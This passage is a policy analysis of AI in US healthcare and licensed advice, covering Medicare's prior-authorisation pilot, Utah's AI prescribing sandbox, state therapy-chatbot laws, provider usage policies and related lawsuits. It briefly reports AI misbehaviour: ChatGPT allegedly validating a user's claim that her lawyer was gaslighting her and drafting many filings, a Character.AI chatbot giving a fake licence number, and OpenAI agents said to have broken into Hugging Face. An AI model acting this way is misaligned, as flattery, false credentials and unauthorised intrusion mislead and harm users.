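*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters the agency sent to four of the six companies in the first three months. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its deadline was three days. At ten minutes each, one doctor could read 459 files in about ten working days, so careful reading probably did not cause the backlog. Genzeon took responsibility and blamed a rushed start. Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete decision letters, and the agency questioned its pattern of denials.

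The letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) is more critical and points to reports of patient harm in the records. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that sued to obtain them. Hospitals in Washington told their association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

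Patients in the six states are getting less of this care. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared these states with the rest of the country and found that steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the first six months and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. This is the most important question about the trial, and researchers cannot settle it by counting procedures.

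Congress may end WISeR first. In June, a House committee voted to cut off WISeR's funding, but that bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December.

The House also passed a bill on 2 December to speed up prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage. The bill would let the health department set deadlines that include "real-time" decisions, according to News India Times' *House Passes Rep. Ami Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation To Improve Healthcare Access* (2026). A physician cannot review a file in real time, so such a deadline would be safe only for approvals.

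### Measuring a review by time, record or outcome

Review times are more useful as a warning sign than as a legal minimum. If a doctor's median review takes four seconds, the regulator should ask to see her files. A legal minimum would be easy to measure and would have stopped reviews of 1.2 seconds, but a doctor could meet it by leaving a file open without reading it. No single minimum would suit every case either, since a minute is too long for a duplicate claim and far too short for a month in a nursing facility.

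A rule could require the doctor to name the fact in the patient's file that justifies the denial, which would at least rule out blank letters. A written reason used to be harder to fake than time spent on a review, but a language model can now write a convincing, specific reason for any denial in seconds, and the doctor can sign it. Logs of which documents the doctor opened are better evidence, though they cannot show that she thought about them.

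Outcomes come closest to what patients care about. Too few people appeal for appeals to be a good measure, so somebody has to check a random sample of denials. An independent doctor could review 400 from one insurer without seeing what the AI or the first doctor had concluded. At ten minutes each, this would take 67 hours and would estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points. The regulator could also plant a few files with known errors to see whether the reviewers catch them, as researchers do in experiments on doctors' reliance on AI.

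Doctors disagree about what is medically necessary, so the second opinion will sometimes be wrong. Sampling also comes too late for patients whose care the insurer has already refused, so it cannot replace a physician's review before each denial. But a regulator could use it to check whether that review has any effect. The Medicare agency already cuts WISeR companies' pay for poor quality scores, and it could base those scores on a sample like this.

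## Utah's trials of AI that prescribes

Utah lets a few companies' software decide on prescriptions. At first, doctors check each decision before it reaches the pharmacy. Later they check each one afterwards, and finally they check only a sample. The founder of Garfield.Law planned to reduce checks in a similar way in England, but nobody published a test for when he could do so. Utah published its stages, although its first agreement has no pass mark for moving between them.

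### How Utah suspends a rule

Utah law normally allows only licensed people to prescribe. The state makes exceptions through a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator suspends named rules for one company, for a limited time and on conditions. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency that enforces a rule must also sign any agreement to suspend it. In medicine, this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, the office can extend it twice, and the state can end it at any time for any reason.

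The office wants evidence on whether to change the rule permanently. It also has a duty to foster innovation, and it audits the companies for which it has relaxed the rules, so outside checks on the results are especially valuable.

### What the Doctronic agreement allows

The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a start-up that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) is the final text, despite its title. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, prescription renewals began in December and cost patients $4 each.

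For example, a man in a rural county might run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. He opens an account, proves his identity through an outside verification company and photographs his pill bottle. The software reads the label, matches the name to his and checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. If a doctor has since changed his dose, the software sends the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. Otherwise it asks why he takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests. If his answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends his pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as AI-generated.

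The software may renew prescriptions only for drugs on a list of 192. Many are fairly harmless, such as vitamins and antacids, but the list also includes antidepressants and blood thinners. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

Under the refusal rules, the software must pass a case to a doctor if the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can also ask for one.

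These checks depend heavily on what the patient reports. If the man forgets that a hospital test last month showed his kidneys getting worse, neither his pill bottle nor his prescription history will reveal it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the trial, and compared this with the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, because doctors often do so without speaking to the patient, but the man's own doctor could at least open his record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, lists better requirements on health records among the later improvements to the trial.

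The agreement also requires Doctronic to log every decision and send the state a monthly report on how many requests the software accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, and what patients complained about. However, it lifts the duty under Utah's telehealth law to keep medical records and make them available to patients. A patient whose prescription renewal went wrong might therefore struggle to find out which questions the software asked. Federal privacy law still applies and may let the patient request some of this information.

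### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

Each renewal carries the name of a doctor who works with Doctronic. Once the software sends renewals directly, that doctor will not see the case beforehand. The Division of Professional Licensing has promised not to discipline doctors who rely on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and have no direct contact with the patient.

The agreement waives none of patients' legal remedies, so a patient harmed by the software can sue Doctronic and perhaps the named doctor. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company behind the AI bears the responsibility a signing doctor normally would. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and the state requires companies in the sandbox to carry insurance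 or set money aside.

The state's promise not to enforce licensing standards against the doctors is fair to them, because it would be harsh to discipline someone for a decision that the state allowed software to make. Few doctors would agree to be named without the promise. But it removes much of the reason for naming a doctor, since her licence is no longer at risk if a prescription is wrongly renewed. It is also hard to reconcile with the state's FAQ, which tells patients that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

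### From checking every renewal to checking a sample

The agreement sets out three stages of review. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly and doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month, examine the escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

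Several press and law-firm accounts don't match the signed text. Becker's reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gave the same threshold but followed it directly with a 10% sample, omitting the stage in which doctors review 1,000 patients' renewals.

The state has since adopted something close to the per-class threshold. Each group of medicines now moves to the second stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement on the original rule, under which the first 250 patients could all have been taking statins and blood pressure pills. The software could then have renewed blood thinners without a doctor's review, before a doctor had checked any of its blood thinner renewals. If the new groups follow the classes in the drug list, doctors may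 still check few of these renewals, because aspirin is in the same class as the blood thinners and could account for most of the 250.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no minimum rate. Utah's next agreement, which covers Legion Health, does set one. Legion renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, while some other states are banning AI therapy. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

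### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewers did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The software escalated the other 28% of requests to a doctor. TechTarget reports that doctors judged 31% of these escalations too cautious.

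Out of 1,000 requests, then, the software would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would approve about 655 and question 65. The second doctor would accept about 43 of those, leaving 22 that neither approved. The software would escalate the other 280 requests, about 87 of which would not have needed a doctor.

The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so her review could raise the figure but not lower it. If she had also reviewed the 655 approvals, she would probably have questioned some of them.

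According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other. This is only mildly reassuring, because the second doctor overruled the first about two thirds of the time. If doctors disagree this much about difficult renewals, one doctor's agreement is weak evidence that a renewal was right. Even so, neither 91% nor 97% would have met Legion's first threshold.

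Doctronic's reviewing doctors supplied the data, and they were grading the product of a company they work with. They could see the AI's recommendation when they decided, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate.

There is little independent evidence so far. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the trial, mentions an outside team that attacked the software to look for weaknesses. The team found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. According to the slides, an independent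 evaluation has begun, but its results do not appear to be public.

Supporters also often cite a study of urgent-care visits in which Doctronic's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 cases. Both of the company's founders are among the study's authors. The study did not test renewals, and the software's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of the cases.

### What a clean record can prove

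Even if none of the first 250 renewals causes serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be too high. If each renewal has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing none in 250 is (1 − *p*)^250, which is about 5% when *p* is 1.2%. Finding no serious harm in 250 renewals therefore rules out only rates above about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit.

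At a rate of 1.2%, 100,000 renewals would seriously harm 1,200 people. The real rate is probably far lower, since most of the drugs are familiar and the patients already take them, but 250 cases are too few to show that. If the next 1,000 cases are also clean, the upper limit falls to 0.24%, or 240 people per 100,000 renewals.

These figures also hold only if someone would notice the harm. In the first stage, a doctor can stop a dangerous renewal, so the absence of harm is partly due to her work. It is more useful to count how many of the software's recommendations would have caused harm if nobody had stopped them. In later stages, a patient who becomes ill might tell a hospital but not Doctronic, which has to report only the bad outcomes it knows about.

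Sampling can also miss a small number of harmful renewals. If five renewals in a month are harmful and doctors review a random 10% of all renewals, the chance that they review none of the five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If they review only 5%, which the agreement allows, the chance is about 77%. To have a 95% chance of reviewing at least one of the five, they would need to review about 45% of all renewals.

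A 10% sample is much better at finding common faults. If a bad software update caused 50 harmful renewals, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.5%, provided the doctors recognised the problem when they saw it.

Doctors could also learn more from the same number of reviews by choosing the cases carefully. If the software makes 1,000 renewals a month and 100 are for blood thinners, it makes more sense to check most of those, plus a few dozen others at random, than to spend much of the time on vitamins. The agreement does not require this, though it does require the quarterly review of escalated cases. The software has already flagged those as difficult, so its unnoticed mistakes will mostly be among the renewals it approved.

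### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to "immediately suspend" the Doctronic trial, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). They complained that nobody had consulted them before the state authorised the trial, and accused the state of letting financial motives override patient safety. They wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every such proposal in advance.

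The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce refused to stop the trial. Its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) thanked the board's members for their clinical expertise. Officials said several medical professionals had reviewed the trial before launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that officials also denied any motive except finding the best policy and invited the board to discuss Doctronic's monthly reports.

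The board was right that it should have been consulted earlier. Doctronic's proposal had presented the trial as a chance for the medical board to learn and promised to share results with it, so it is odd that the members heard about it so late. Their case for immediate suspension was weaker, because a doctor was still checking every renewal before it went out. They could more easily have defended a demand to delay the second stage until someone independent had checked the results.

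Other critics focused on those later stages. In July, Public Citizen (2026) published a group letter warning that trials like Utah's make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The signatories argued that renewing a prescription takes judgment, because the patient's condition may have changed or a blood test may be overdue. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

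Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) treats the dispute as doctors resisting cheaper care. Doctors have a financial interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, but they may still be right about the risks. Patients also come to harm when they stop taking their medicine because they can't get a renewal. A good trial would compare the software with what these patients would otherwise have done, including going without.

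The board had no veto because Utah's law gives that power to the AI office and the relevant agency. The director of the Division of Professional Licensing had signed for the agency. The board's letter is on the same division's letterhead.

The state has since given the board a larger role. A working group of board members now meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals, about 40 of which were pending when the office presented its slides. Outside evaluators will also vet new proposals. Besides changing the 250-prescription threshold, the state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Doctronic's first term ended in October, and it is unclear whether the office has extended it.

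### First-time prescriptions for acne

On 5 October, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions to Utah adults who have not seen a doctor about their skin. Nolla's software also makes the diagnosis, whereas Doctronic and Legion can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed.

A patient pays $4.99 a month, photographs her face from five angles and fills in her medical history. The software scores her acne from clear to severe and selects a treatment that doctors approved in advance. According to HealthDay (2026), it can choose from only eight creams and gels. The state's "hard stops" require the software to halt or pass the case to a doctor if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

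John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, had warned in June that renewals were the start of a slippery slope towards AI ordering diagnostic tests. The state did soon go further, but the acne trial is probably safer than Doctronic's, even though it lets software do more. The wrong acne cream usually causes redness or peeling, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause serious bleeding. The bigger dangers in the acne trial are that the software will mistake another skin disease for acne, or prescribe to a patient who does not yet know she is pregnant.

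The state also wrote stricter rules this time. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that in the first stage, two doctors review every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, doctors review every case afterwards, and in the last, they review at least 10% of cases. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement between its software and the doctors, no missed hard stops and the office's approval. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the trial, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and have doctors review everything again.

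Accounts differ on the size of the second stage and the frequency of reviews. HealthDay reports 100 patients in the first stage and 400 in the second, with weekly reviews and then monthly samples. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports 500 for the second stage, with daily reviews and then weekly samples. The 500 may include the first 100 patients.

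The 95% threshold works reasonably well on 100 patients. Software that doctors would agree with only 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of passing. The separate condition on hard stops matters because agreement alone would be a poor test of safety. An agreement rate gives a disagreement over two similar creams the same weight as one over a prescription for a pregnant patient.

But the first 100 patients may include very few who should trigger a hard stop. If there are five and the software catches them all, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients in general, by the same arithmetic as before. Testing the software on hundreds of invented patients who should each trigger a hard stop would solve this. The state says independent firms will stress-test the safeguards. Nolla also tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before launch, according to its medical adviser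 in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

The state approved two other trials at the same time. August AI will renew long-term medicines for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and draft exercise plans, which physical therapists will review at first. Neither trial had begun by early October.

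### What Utah cannot waive

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's software is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should have reviewed it first.

Software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that supports medical decisions. To qualify, it must advise a health professional and let her independently review the basis for its advice, so that she does not rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images.

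Doctronic's software might qualify for the exemption in the first stage, when a doctor can read the patient's answers and the reasons for the recommendation before she decides. It probably loses the exemption in the second stage, when Utah lets it act alone, because the exemption depends on a professional making the decision. No doctor sees the case until the renewal has gone out, and the pharmacist is given an order to fill rather than advice to assess. Nolla's software probably never qualified, even with two doctors checking, because it analyses photographs of the patient's skin.

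Losing the exemption would not automatically make the trials illegal. The FDA could review and clear the software, or decide that the risk is too low to warrant action. In January it said the matter was outside its purview, and by July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, thinks it may keep deferring to the states, as it has on medical marijuana, or may act later. Companies that expand because the FDA has not acted run the risk that it will intervene later.

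Federal law also requires prescription drugs to be prescribed by a licensed practitioner, which helps explain why each renewal carries a doctor's name. Utah says a doctor approves every renewal, "either directly or through the protocol" that doctors set for the software. There is some precedent for this, since doctors already authorise nurses to give vaccines under standing orders. But nurses have their own licences, and a court might not accept that a doctor prescribed a drug to someone whose case the doctor never saw. Utah's promise not to discipline the doctor would not be a defence under federal law.

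The FDA usually regulates medical products, and states license the people who practise medicine. AI that prescribes is partly a product and partly a practitioner, so each authority can leave the hard questions to the other. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, told Politico in January that the state would take care of its side and "the FDA is going to figure out what it's going to figure out".

His office's slides include an idea for dividing the work between the FDA and the state. The FDA would evaluate the software, as a counterpart to a doctor's training. The state would then supervise it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could act against it afterwards. The FDA's evaluation would give patients some evidence of safety before the software treats anyone, whereas Utah now gathers that evidence mostly during the trial. The state would still have to decide what a licence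 means for software, which has no livelihood to lose as a doctor does, and who pays when the software makes a mistake.

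## When AI must decline: therapy laws and providers' rules on licensed advice

Illinois and Nevada have rules on what AI must refuse to do in mental health care, while Utah and California mostly regulate how AI presents itself to users. A therapist in Illinois may not let software comfort a distressed client, but Utah lets a company's software renew antidepressant prescriptions. AI companies also have their own rules about advice that normally requires a licence. These rules restrict the companies' customers more than their chatbots, which still answer most questions of this kind.

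### What an Illinois therapist may give to AI

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, except religious counselling and peer support.

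The Act also limits how therapists use AI. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. It may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves the plan.

Suppose a therapist's software sends appointment reminders, which the Act allows as administrative support. At midnight a client replies that she can't face coming because she hasn't slept for days. The software may offer her another appointment but may not reassure her, because the Act counts reassurance and empathy as therapeutic communication. On a literal reading, it also may not check her reply for signs of despair and alert the therapist, since that would mean detecting a mental state. That part of the ban seems too broad, because the therapist would still make every decision, and an alert would let her make this one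 several hours sooner.

AI may also write session notes and find outside services for a client. If it works from a recording or transcript of the session, the therapist must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what purpose. The client must then agree in writing and can change his mind later. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. NHS England asks doctors who use AI scribes only to tell the patient. The stricter rule suits therapy, where a recording may contain things the client has told nobody else.

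The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so its limits on AI use don't appear to apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the Act would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. It is unclear whether the department has fined anyone yet. The Act itself gives clients no right to sue.

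General chatbots are the hardest case. If a woman tells ChatGPT that she has barely slept since her father died, and it replies with sympathy and a plan for the week, the reply looks a lot like a service to improve her mental health. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, but legislators probably had books and worksheets in mind. The Department will find it much easier to act against an app that advertises an AI therapist, though the app's owner might then remove the word "therapist" and keep operating the app.

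### How Nevada, Utah and California differ

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 2025, is clearer about general chatbots. It bans AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, so ChatGPT probably falls outside the ban. But no AI company may state or imply that its system can provide such care, or call it a therapist, counsellor or doctor. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation.

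Nevada's limits on clinicians are stricter than those in Illinois, and they cover psychiatrists. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes, and they must independently check its work on the notes and bills. Drafting a treatment plan does not seem to qualify, even if the clinician reads the whole draft. A clinician who breaks these rules is accountable to her licensing board.

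Utah allows therapy chatbots but regulates how companies run them. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a chatbot must tell users that it is AI before they first use it, whenever they return after a week away, and whenever they ask. The company may not sell what users type or use it to choose advertisements for other products. Each violation carries a fine of up to $2,500. A separate Utah law requires disclosure in other high-risk conversations, including financial, legal and medical ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.

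Utah also gives these companies a defence if the state accuses them of unlicensed practice. To use it, a company must have filed a written safety policy and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists help develop the chatbot, how the chatbot responds immediately to a risk of physical harm, and how the company tests that the chatbot is no riskier than therapy with a licensed therapist.

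The statute is less demanding than it sounds, because it does not require the state to approve the policy or see the test results, and the company may review its own safety. The comparison with a therapist is also wrong for many users, since someone on a six-month waiting list needs to know whether the chatbot is better than waiting.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) forbids AI companies to use titles or phrases, in advertising or in the product, that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. It covers all the health professions but does not restrict the advice itself. The licensing boards enforce the rule and can ask a court to stop a violation. Each use of a forbidden phrase is a separate violation.

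A chatbot that told a patient to double her heart medicine would not break California's AB 489 unless it also implied that a licensed person was advising her. The law is narrow, but a board could often prove a violation with a screenshot, whereas Illinois might have to argue at a hearing that a conversation was therapy.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their users

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid building or offering AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Users also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials.

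The October 2025 wording was broader than the new wording, which leaves a tenant free to ask ChatGPT about her own lease. The October version barred the "provision" of such advice, which could have covered her question. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* pointed out at the time that people could still ask for legal and medical advice and that OpenAI was essentially trying to limit its liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* described Google and Anthropic as shifting responsibility to users in much the same way.

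The policy also leaves OpenAI free to answer, because it binds OpenAI's users and not OpenAI. A start-up that builds a chatbot for tenants on OpenAI's model must involve a lawyer, while ChatGPT can give the same tenant the same advice without one. People may rely more on a product that advertises legal help, which is some reason for the difference, even though the lease and the model are the same in both cases.

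Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the document tracker ConductAtlas, sets two conditions for recommendations in high-risk areas such as law, medicine, personal finance and insurance. First, a qualified person who has authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before anyone acts on it. That person must hold a licence if the law requires one for the work. Second, the recipient must be told that AI helped, but need not be told which one.

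Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes an earlier version that applied these conditions only to consumer-facing uses. The current version also covers decisions about people, such as refusing an insurance claim. It allows AI to approve clinician-ordered care without human review, but a partial approval needs a reviewer. California's SB 1120, on insurers' software, makes a similar distinction less explicitly.

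Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who types into Claude. Read literally, it might require a woman who asks about her own medicine to find a doctor before reading the reply. Anthropic presumably means its conditions to apply only to people who pass advice on to others, and it could say so plainly.

Both policies limit what customers may use the model for, and in many cases require prior review, but neither requires the model itself to refuse. The main penalty for breaking the rules is losing access to the service. The companies have limited means of checking compliance. Anthropic might see that a clinic uses Claude to suggest doses, but it can't easily see whether the clinic's nurse reads the suggestions.

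### One question about a dose, asked three ways

Anthropic's exclusions give the clearest test of where general information ends. They allow AI to explain how a treatment works without applying it to the person's circumstances, and to explain advice a qualified person has already given. Recommending or adjusting a dose for someone counts as a high-risk recommendation.

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on Claude, and a customer asks about paracetamol, the common painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen. She could ask:

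1. "What is the most paracetamol an adult can take in a day?"
2. "I weigh 45 kilos and have liver disease. How much can I take?"
3. "My doctor told me to take one tablet every eight hours. Does that include the night?"

The chatbot can answer the first question without review because the answer is on the packet. A pharmacist or another qualified person would have to review the answer to the second. The chatbot can answer the third because it only has to explain her doctor's instruction. But if she adds that she missed this morning's tablet and asks whether to take two tonight, she needs a new recommendation, and the pharmacist has to review it.

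OpenAI's policy would probably produce similar results for the pharmacy, but it does not define "tailored" or "appropriate involvement", and local law determines whether advice requires a licence. If the customer asked ChatGPT all three questions at home, the rule about building tools for others would not apply. AB 489 would allow every answer as long as the chatbot did not pose as a pharmacist.

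The distinction is reasonable for a business with a pharmacist on duty. It works badly as a rule for when a chatbot should refuse, because the first question can be more dangerous than the second. A customer with liver disease who asks only for the maximum adult dose will get a figure that may be too high for her. If she mentions her liver, the chatbot can warn her. If it refused whenever people described themselves, they would learn to leave out the facts that matter most.

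It would also be easy to get around. She could ask about the maximum for "a 45-kilo adult with liver disease" and get personal advice presented as general information. A better rule would let chatbots use what she says about herself to warn her, but leave the decision to raise a dose to a clinician.

Disclaimers do little to settle whether an AI should decline. Rakoff noted in *Heppner* that Claude disclaims giving legal advice, yet Heppner used it to prepare legal arguments for his own defence. A sentence telling the customer to consult a pharmacist is useful if it explains why her liver makes this urgent, but she will probably skip it if it comes below a confident answer that already gives a dose.

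### The insurer that sued OpenAI

Providers try to make users responsible for advice through their policies, but a lawsuit in Chicago could make OpenAI responsible as well. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) sets out the allegations. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for disability benefits with the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life and gave up any future claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about possible errors in the settlement. He told her there were none and that she could not reopen the case.

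She uploaded her correspondence with her lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly agreed, and its reply described him as dismissing her perspective. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion that ChatGPT had drafted, which the court denied in February 2025. She also brought Nippon Life into a second lawsuit. The insurer attributes at least 44 filings to ChatGPT, while *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) puts the total above 60.

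Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI on 4 March, accusing it of interfering with a settlement, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. The insurer wants $10.3 million and an end to ChatGPT's legal services (The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance*, 2026). In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the insurer should pursue people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The case was still pending on 9 October.

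Kalish reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and also argues that it predicts words and so cannot have the knowledge or intent that the insurer alleges. These arguments are compatible, since a legal textbook can be very useful to a litigant without intending anything, though Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent. The comparison is limited, however, because a textbook cannot read a woman's letters from her lawyer and tell her that he is gaslighting her.

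Nippon Life replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It argues that OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. It also quotes OpenAI's report on the agents that broke into Hugging Face, in which OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a goal. That seems weak evidence about a chatbot that answered one woman's questions at least a year earlier.

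The argument about intent matters mainly for the claims of interference and abuse of process. For the claim of unlicensed practice, the judge may have to decide whether a company practises law when its software drafts a motion for a named person's case. Illinois lets people write their own court papers but does not let an unlicensed friend do it for them. OpenAI wants the court to treat ChatGPT as a tool Dela Torre used, like a word processor, while Nippon Life wants it treated like an unlicensed friend who drafted the papers.

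The insurer, Nippon Life, also made the odd choice to rely on Illinois's Attorney Act, which legislators wrote for unlicensed individuals, rather than the state's newer 1917 law against corporations practising law. OpenAI could therefore win on the wording of the Act, and that ruling would settle little for other companies.

It is also odd that the insurer, Nippon Life, is suing rather than Dela Torre. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court explained that the Attorney Act protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". By the insurer's own account, Dela Torre took the bad advice. She lost her lawyers and months of her time, and she would get nothing if Nippon Life won.

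### Fake licences and a bill in New York

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to AI characters, and asked a state court to stop its chatbots from unlawfully practising medicine (Fortune, 2026). One character, Emilie, was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" (Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor*, 2026). According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, a chatbot on the service claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a fake licence number.

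Users have created more than 18 million characters on the service, so the company can argue that it did not write Emilie and that people know she is fictional. Her description reads like the start of a role-play. A licence number is harder to excuse, because people use licence numbers to check that a doctor is real. California's AB 489 would suit this case better than Pennsylvania's general Medical Practice Act, because falsely claiming a licence would probably be enough to violate the California law.

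At least eight other states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026, and Iowa's complaint alleges dangerous medical advice, according to Japan Today's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*. A state that sues this way can focus on whether OpenAI harmed or deceived people, without first proving that a chatbot practised medicine.

New York's bill S7263 would let users sue the companies that own or operate chatbots. Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* says the original version would bar these companies from letting a chatbot give "substantive" advice that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave it. A company that only licenses the underlying model to the operator would be exempt. A patient could therefore sue a hospital over its chatbot, but not the developer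 of the chatbot's model. She could sue OpenAI over ChatGPT because OpenAI operates it. Dechert notes that operators would have to tell users they are dealing with AI, but that doing so would not protect them from liability. In Utah, companies do get some protection if they file safety policies.

A committee of the New York State Bar Association (2026) supported the bill. AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead* reports objections from industry and civil liberties groups, who fear it would discourage innovation and lead to censorship. AGG also thinks "substantive" is too vague, especially for a chatbot inside a clinic's patient portal, where licensed staff are already involved. The paracetamol questions support this objection, because the maximum dose on the packet is substantive by any ordinary meaning, so a cautious operator might block even that.

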